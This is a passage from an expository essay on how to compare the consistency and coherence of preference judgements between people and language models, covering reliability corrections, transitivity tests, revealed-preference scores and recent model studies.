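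The shares depend on the setup as well as the models. A lower temperature would reduce the residual and so raise every other share, even if the models' reactions to the words hadn't changed. Adding many similar words would shrink the word term. Researchers should therefore compare the variances themselves, on the same words and the same scale, before comparing percentages.

### What a correction can't show

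Suppose people answer a set of yes-or-no questions with a random error rate of 10%, and a model always gives each person's usual answer. After correction, the correlation between the people and the model is 1.0. The people still repeat their answers only 82% of the time, while the model repeats its answers 100% of the time. The correction shows that their underlying answers agree, but it doesn't remove this difference in consistency.

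If the claim is about how consistently people and models repeat their answers, people's error is part of what the study measures. Researchers can fairly try to remove error caused by their own survey, such as from fatigue or carelessness, but they have to do it by collecting better data. They can't do it with a reliability coefficient, because it doesn't distinguish a tired participant from one who would waver on the question at any time.

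An inaccurate reliability estimate also makes the correction inaccurate. Suppose a model's scores correlate 0.60 with people's, and the true reliabilities are 0.75 for people and 0.87 for the model. The corrected correlation is 0.74. If the researcher underestimates the human reliability as 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.91, which makes the model seem to agree with people more than it does.

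Common estimates of reliability can be too low, which makes the correction too large. A retest after two years counts real changes of mind as error, and agreement between raters counts real disagreement as error. Cronbach's alpha is usually too low for a questionnaire that covers several different subjects. If people remember their earlier answers, a retest overestimates reliability and the correction is too small.

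A corrected correlation can exceed 1. Kolling and colleagues collected their ratings in two rounds, and the average ratings from the two rounds correlated between 0.66 and 0.81. After correction, the correlations were 1.02 to 1.03, which they reasonably attributed to estimation error. A value far above 1 would suggest that a reliability estimate was much too low, and reporting it as a perfect correlation of 1 would hide the problem.

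The correction doesn't add information either. If the 95% confidence interval for the 0.60 correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.70, dividing by the wrong reliabilities widens it to 0.76 to 1.06. Uncertainty about the reliabilities would widen it further, so a corrected figure should appear with its own interval and beside the uncorrected figure.

Spearman's formula assumes that errors are random and unrelated, but someone who ticks "agree" throughout makes the same error every time. If a digital twin learns from that person's earlier answers, it may also predict "agree" throughout, and the two will match for reasons unrelated to the person's opinions. The correction would then inflate a correlation that was already too high.

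Finally, even a corrected correlation of 1.0 would not reveal that one group rates consistently lower than the other. The models in Kolling and colleagues' study rated properties about one point lower than people did on the seven-point scale, both for words alone and in the weakening sentences. That gap accounted for more than 40% of the models' squared error in those two conditions.

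## Telling random error from incoherent preferences

Random error weakens correlations, and it can also make a person with a clear ranking contradict themselves. Researchers often judge coherence by counting circular sets of choices, such as tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. The count means little until we know how many of these sets error alone would produce.

### Circles from error alone

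Suppose a person truly ranks A over B over C, and each choice they make goes against that ranking with probability e. Their three choices form a circle in two cases. They may get only the choice between A and C wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or get that one right and the other two wrong, which has probability e²(1 − e). Together,

chance of a circle = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

Someone with a firm order of preference makes a circle in 9% of sets of three when their error rate is e = 0.10, and in 16% when e = 0.20. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice makes a circle in 25%. A person who chooses between every pair of 20 snacks faces 1,140 sets of three, so with an error rate of 10% they would make about 103 circles despite having a firm order.

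A person whose preferences are circular, and who slips just as often, makes a circle with probability (1 − e)³ + e³, or 73% at e = 0.10. One circle is therefore only modest evidence of circular preferences, especially if few people have them. Repeating the three choices gives much stronger evidence. At the same error rate, the person with a ranking makes the same circle twice 0.7% of the time, compared with 53% for the person with circular preferences.

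People also make more errors when they value two options almost equally, and *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* notes that people's circular judgements concentrate among such options. A list of 20 similar snacks will produce more circular judgements than a list with obvious favourites, whoever is choosing.

### Choice probabilities instead of single choices

A better test offers each pair many times and estimates how often the person picks each option. Let P(A,B) be the chance that they pick A over B. Researchers then check one of two conditions for every set of three options in which P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least ½:

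- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least ½.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C).

If the weak condition holds throughout, one ranking can account for the choices, with an error rate of at most 50% on each pair. If A ranks above B and B above C, the strong condition also requires the error rate for A and C to be no higher than for either of the other pairs, because A and C are furthest apart and should be the easiest to choose between.

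Sensible people can break the strong condition. Suppose someone can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and picks each half the time. They always choose Paris with €10 of spending money over Paris without it. But when the choice is between Paris with €10 and Rome, they pick Paris perhaps 52% of the time. The strong condition requires 100%, because they choose Paris with €10 over Paris alone 100% of the time. A failure of the strong condition can therefore simply mean that some pairs are harder to compare than others.

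The person might also have several rankings and switch between them. Imagine someone who ranks lunches as soup, salad, pasta on a third of days, as salad, pasta, soup on another third, and as pasta, soup, salad on the rest. Over a year they choose soup over salad two thirds of the time, salad over pasta two thirds of the time, and pasta over soup two thirds of the time. The totals are circular and break the weak condition, although the person had a coherent ranking every day. A mixture of rankings has its own condition for each set of three:

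P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, point out that neither test implies the other. Someone who always picks A over B, always picks B over C, and splits evenly between A and C passes the weak condition but fails the mixture test, since 1 + 1 − ½ is more than 1. (With six or more options, a mixture has to meet further conditions as well.)

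### Are people's preferences circular?

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people made systematically circular choices between gambles. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged that interpretation in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), where they reconsidered his data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They argued that violations of weak stochastic transitivity don't prove that preferences are circular, because a mixture of coherent rankings can also produce them. Such a mixture fitted the data from many of the studies.

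Michael Birnbaum replied the same year with *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. His main objection was that the method uses only the overall proportion for each pair and treats every choice as an independent draw from the mixture. Choices aren't independent in this way if a person keeps one set of preferences for a whole session. Suppose someone has circular preferences in one direction in half of their sessions and in the opposite direction in the other half. Every proportion is then 50%, which a mixture of coherent rankings fits perfectly, even though the person never had a coherent ranking.

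Birnbaum instead repeats each choice within a session. Researchers estimate the error rate from how often the repeated answers disagree, then examine the whole pattern of a person's answers in that session rather than one proportion at a time. This seems the better design for people, because they carry preferences and memories from one question to the next. When a language model receives every question in a fresh conversation with fixed wording, its answers are independent draws, so the simpler method of examining one proportion at a time is much safer.

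### Scoring choices made on a budget

Economists have another way to test coherence, which doesn't require asking the same question twice. They give a person a series of budgets at different prices and look for contradictions between the purchases. An example from Nitsch and Kalenscher (2021), in *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, can be adapted to show how it works. An investor has €600 to spend on each of two days:

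| | Price of a share in A | Price of a share in B | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | €200 | €150 | 3 shares of A |
| Day 2 | €150 | €200 | 3 shares of B |

On the first day, three shares of B would have cost only €450, so the investor seems to prefer three shares of A. On the second day, three shares of A would have cost only €450, but the investor bought B. No stable preferences in which more is better can produce both purchases. The investor broke the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which also covers longer chains, in which a person reveals that they prefer X to Y and Y to Z but later picks Z when X is cheaper.

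The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. The researcher shrinks every budget by the same fraction until the contradictions disappear, and the score is the fraction that remains. If the investor had only €450 to spend each day, the rejected shares would have used up the whole budget, and the investor could be indifferent between the two purchases. The score is therefore 450 / 600 = 0.75. A perfectly coherent person scores 1, and a score of 0.98 is roughly what we would expect from someone who wastes up to 2% of their money.

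The score depends only on the worst contradiction, so one careless answer can lower it as much as several. If nine people in ten score 1 and the tenth scores 0.75 because of one slip, the group's average is 0.975. Long sessions probably make slips more common. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, mentally tired participants' attitudes to risky gains had a correlation of 0.56 with their earlier attitudes, compared with 0.94 in the control group.

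### GPT-3.5 and 347 Americans

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of this score on a language model. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. In each of four areas, the model divided 100 points between a pair of options 25 times, at changing exchange rates. The four pairs were two risky investments, money today or in a month, money for oneself or for a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. The researchers ran each set of 25 decisions 100 times at temperature 0.

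They also randomly assigned 347 people from a representative US sample to one of three conditions. One group saw the standard questions. Another saw the same budgets with the prices reworded from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". The third picked one of 11 listed options instead of dividing the points freely. The table shows average scores.

| Task | People, standard questions | GPT-3.5, standard questions | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
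|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

On the standard questions, the model scored higher than people in all four tasks, and between 81 and 95 of its 100 runs contained no contradictions. When the questions changed, people's scores fell, at least in the risk and time tasks, but the model's fell further. Its original lead was only 0.01 to 0.04, so people were probably ahead in at least some of the changed conditions. A researcher who had started with the other wording might well have reported that people were more consistent than the model.

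Chen and colleagues suspect that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, splitting points evenly when the price format was unfamiliar and going "all or nothing" when given a list. Their estimates of the model's preferences suggest that it may have used a simple rule on the standard questions as well. The estimates come from a formula with two numbers. The first is the weight on one of the two goods, where 0.5 means equal weight. The second is how strongly the buyer shifts spending towards the better bargain, where 0 means always spending half the points on each good and 1 means spending them all on the bargain.

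| | Weight, across the four tasks | Pull of the bargain, across the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.33 to 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.47 to 0.52 |

A high score shows that choices fit together, but not why they do. Someone who divides their points in proportion to the two exchange rates on the screen would get exactly 0.5 for both numbers and a perfect score of 1, without any opinion about risk, patience or food. I am guessing that the model did something like this, but it would explain why its preferences about meat seemed almost the same as its preferences about money for strangers.

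### How little room there is near 1

People scored from 0.963 in the food task to 0.985 in the time task, so a perfect model could lead them by at most 0.037 and 0.015 respectively. GPT-3.5 achieved 80% to 97% of the possible lead. Its advantage is statistically clear but amounts to one to four points out of 100, and the score can't distinguish between respondents who both reach 1. It would be more informative to report how many people and how many runs made no contradictions, or how many contradictions each made.

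Researchers simulate random choosers to check that a high score is hard to get. People can only contradict themselves if the budgets cross, so that each purchase was affordable under the other budget. With a handful of budgets that rarely cross, even someone choosing at random may score 1. Chen and colleagues simulated people who picked a random point on each budget, and 99.9% of them broke the axiom at least once. The simulated people scored lower than GPT-3.5 and the real participants, so the test was demanding enough to detect careless choosing.

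In Nitsch and Kalenscher's experiment, students saw a tilted cube, waited, and chose which of five other cubes came closest to its position. The five cubes traded off tilt in one direction against tilt in another, as a budget trades off two goods. The students' coherence scores were indistinguishable from those of random choice, and their scores in two blocks of trials were essentially unrelated. Nitsch and Kalenscher concluded that their data were too poor to test their hypothesis about memory, probably because the cubes were too hard to tell apart.

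The choice of people matters as much as the choice of task. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* (Li, Casalino and colleagues, 2022) compared 284 American doctors with 993 people from a broad US panel who had done the same task, dividing money between themselves and a stranger. The doctors' consistency scores averaged 0.96 and the panel's 0.86. Chen and colleagues' American sample averaged 0.967 on a similar task. Part of the difference may come from the number of decisions, because 50 budgets offer more chances for a contradiction than 25. Even so, the gap between two groups of people is about three times as large as GPT-3.5's lead over people in Chen and colleagues' task.

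### The 2025 follow-up

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, a team that includes two of the original researchers, repeated the risk and stranger tasks with four newer models. They compared them with the people who had answered the standard questions in 2023. The scores were:

| | Risk | Self and stranger |
|---|---|---|
| People (2023 data) | 0.980 | 0.967 |
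| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 beat people on both tasks, Qwen beat them only on the stranger task, and Llama did worse than people on risk. Earlier experiments with people produced averages of 0.881 to 0.980 for risk, so Llama is below one group and above several others. The follow-up uses the same human data as the 2023 study, so it adds evidence only about models. If those participants were unusually careful or careless, both studies have the same bias.

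The follow-up also changed the format. Putting all 25 decisions into one message lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen, as did offering a list of 21 options, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 still scored well. This is good evidence that by 2025 larger models were largely free of GPT-3.5's sensitivity to format, at least on this task.

In a further test, the researchers drew one score at random from a model and one from the human sample, and worked out which was more likely to have come from a person. For all four models, including two with average scores of 1.000 on risk, the model's score was identified as the human one at least half the time. That can only happen if perfect or nearly perfect scores are common among people too.

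### Moral trade-offs that fit together

People can also satisfy the axiom when the choices are painful. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave 1,745 people a dilemma about ending a war. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save more soldiers, who had been drafted against their will. Participants chose how many civilians to sacrifice in each of 21 scenarios, which varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved per civilian sacrificed. Each person answered all 21 twice, once in this version and once in a version where either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

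Between 71% and 78% of participants, depending on the version, never broke the axiom. A participant could break it up to 152 times, and simulated random choosers did so a median of 61 times. In one of two tougher benchmarks that Guzmán and colleagues built, simulated people responded to the changing numbers as real people did on average, but each of their answers came from a different real participant. They broke the axiom a median of 45 times, so reacting sensibly to the numbers isn't enough to make choices coherent.

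The other benchmark is more useful for separating error from incoherence. The researchers took participants with a perfect record and replaced one of their 21 answers with a random one, to simulate people who have perfectly coherent preferences and make exactly one mistake.

| Original version of the dilemma | Never broke the axiom | Broke it seven times or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% |
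| Participants who made compromises | 59% | 92% |
| Coherent, with one random slip | 39% | 76% |
| Random choosers | about 0% | 1% |

A coherent person who makes one random error goes undetected only 39% of the time, so the real participants must have averaged less than one such error each. If every participant had coherent preferences, about half of them making one error would be enough to leave 71% with no detected inconsistency. That is a random error rate of roughly 2% per choice, though participants may have made fewer errors because they remembered their earlier answers.

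About one in five participants gave the same extreme answer every time, such as never sacrificing a civilian, which guaranteed them a perfect consistency score. The participants who made compromises are therefore the fairer test, and most of them also never contradicted themselves.

People don't always give the same answers to moral questions two weeks later, and averaging their judgements can hide these changes. But the result is strong evidence that, within one sitting, ordinary people can trade off lives as coherently as the theory requires. No language model took the same test, so the result doesn't show whether models would do better.

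### Newer tests of models

Several studies published in 2026 examine whether newer models' choices are consistent. Their conclusions differ considerably, partly because the studies use different options and standards.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven openly available models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a self-driving car should sacrifice. Each pair appeared many times, in both orders and under four wordings.

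For each set of three items, the researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They then simulated how large the shortfall would be if the model had a single ranking and made independent random errors. The real shortfall was larger for nearly every combination of model and task, and it stayed larger when they held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

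Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain such choices. That is a little too strong, because their simulation rules out only error that is independent and of the same kind for every item. It doesn't rule out a single ranking in which some pairs, like Paris and Rome, are unusually hard to choose between, and they acknowledge that they can't fully separate correlated error from a mixture of rankings. The athlete example is better evidence than the general test because the choices form a true circle and violate the weak condition too.

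Their preferred explanation is that a model switches between several rankings. A statistical model that allowed up to five rankings usually predicted new choices as well as or better than one with a single ranking. The evidence for this is clearest on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third by population among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver has only one population, so the inconsistency is in the model's knowledge rather than its values.

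The study of willingness to pay separates noise from incoherence more directly. Six models read a description of a customer's tastes and answered two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels: the most the customer would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change before the customer had no preference between it and another. If a customer would pay up to $300 for one flight and $220 for another, and the flights cost the same, an $80 price change should make them equally attractive.

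The researchers repeated each question and averaged the answers. This reduces random error but doesn't remove lasting disagreement between answers to the two kinds of question, so noise can't explain the large failures of coherence the study found. People may well fail the same test, since their answers also change when the form of a question about money changes.

Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of moral violations, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying exam answers, and asked which was worse. The violations covered seven moral principles, which makes 21 pairs. They came in six levels of severity and two presentation orders, so each model had 12 sets of 21 choices. Instead of sampling answers, the researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each option. Of the 60 sets:

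- 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity
- 13 fitted a mixture of rankings
- 8 fitted one ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time on every pair.

GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets meeting the weak condition and six meeting the 90% standard. Reversing the order in which the two violations appeared changed the ranking, or whether a ranking existed, in 26 of 30 cases.

The 60% pass rate on the weak test is far above chance. With seven principles, only 5,040 of about 2.1 million possible patterns of choices, or 0.24%, fit a single ranking. But the test is stricter than any that people face. A model fails it if it chooses A over B with probability 0.51, B over C with probability 0.51, and A over C with probability 0.49. A person's probabilities can only be estimated from repeated choices. With 20 repeats of each choice, the standard error would be about 11 percentage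 points, so a person with the same probabilities would pass any reasonable statistical test.

Pooling also makes people look more consistent, and studies of people have to pool repeated choices to get probabilities. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, although few of their separate sets had passed the mixture test.

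Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning because they couldn't read the probabilities otherwise. That probably lowered the scores. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, and found that models that reasoned before answering complied more often.

### Coherent choices that don't motivate

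At the other extreme, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that models' choices were highly coherent. Seven models chose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving a certain number of people from a named country. The researchers fitted one ranking to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest, with 94.4% accuracy on average.

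The result from Wasson and colleagues is more compatible with the others than it seems, because they deliberately grouped violations of similar severity, whereas outcomes that involve very different numbers of lives are easy to rank. A model can be 94% predictable overall and still make circular choices among the options it finds hard to separate. If the remaining 5.6% of choices were random errors spread evenly across pairs, those errors alone would make about 5% of sets of three circular.

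Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models acted on these preferences. Each model wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, in which the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work for an outcome the writer ranked highly beat work for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt included a plain request to try hard, the work beat work from the same prompt without the request 76.8% of the time.

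People usually care about the outcomes they choose, so we tend to take their coherent choices as a sign of real goals. Zhou and Ackerman's result suggests that we can't do the same for models. But they didn't include the most capable models, and they didn't test people, who might also write no better for a preferred charity than for one they like less.

Most of this research therefore says little about whether people or models are more coherent:

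| Study | Human group |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, budget choices | 347 people, recruited for the study |
| Wang and colleagues, budget choices | The same people's standard answers, reused |
| Chawla and colleagues, four tasks | Existing data on car dilemmas, pooled across many people |
| *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* | None |
| Wasson and colleagues, moral violations | None |
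| Tak and colleagues, axioms of choice | None for the axiom tests |
| Zhou and Ackerman, preferences and incentives | None |

Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture model to their pooled human data. The largest component (59%) protected children and pregnant women, and another (26%) protected doctors and executives. These components could represent different people, each with one firm ranking, so the result doesn't show how coherent any one person is.

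### The same error model for both sides

A fair comparison gives people and the model the same choices in the same format, repeats every choice, and fits the same error model to each respondent. Researchers then estimate the random error rate e from the repeats and work out how many circles it would produce. Only the excess is evidence of incoherence. If a share c of sets of three are truly circular,

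observed circles = (1 − c) × e(1 − e) + c × ((1 − e)³ + e³)

Suppose people repeat 82% of their choices and make circles in 10% of sets, and a model repeats 98% of its choices and makes circles in 4%:

| | Error rate, e | Circles expected from error | Circles observed | Truly circular sets, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 9% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Model | 0.01 | 1% | 4% | 3.1% |

After allowing for random error, the model has about twice as many truly circular preferences as people do, although a simple count of inconsistencies would make it look more than twice as coherent. The model is steadier but less coherent, and these two findings should be reported separately.

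This example uses one error rate for all pairs, but real studies should estimate a rate for each pair, because near-ties produce more slips than an average rate would predict. Distinguishing 10% circles from 9% takes more than 3,000 independent sets of three, which means many participants. If a mixture of rankings fits the people or the models better than a single ranking does, researchers should try the same mixture on the other group before calling either incoherent.

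Budget studies can follow the same plan. Chen and colleagues generated their prices at random and didn't deliberately repeat any budgets, so their study gives no direct estimate of error. Repeating five of the 25 budgets would give one. The researchers could then simulate respondents who have each participant's fitted preferences and make errors at that participant's rate, as Guzmán and colleagues did with a single error, and do the same for each model. If people's real scores match those of the simulated respondents, error is enough to explain why people score below 1.
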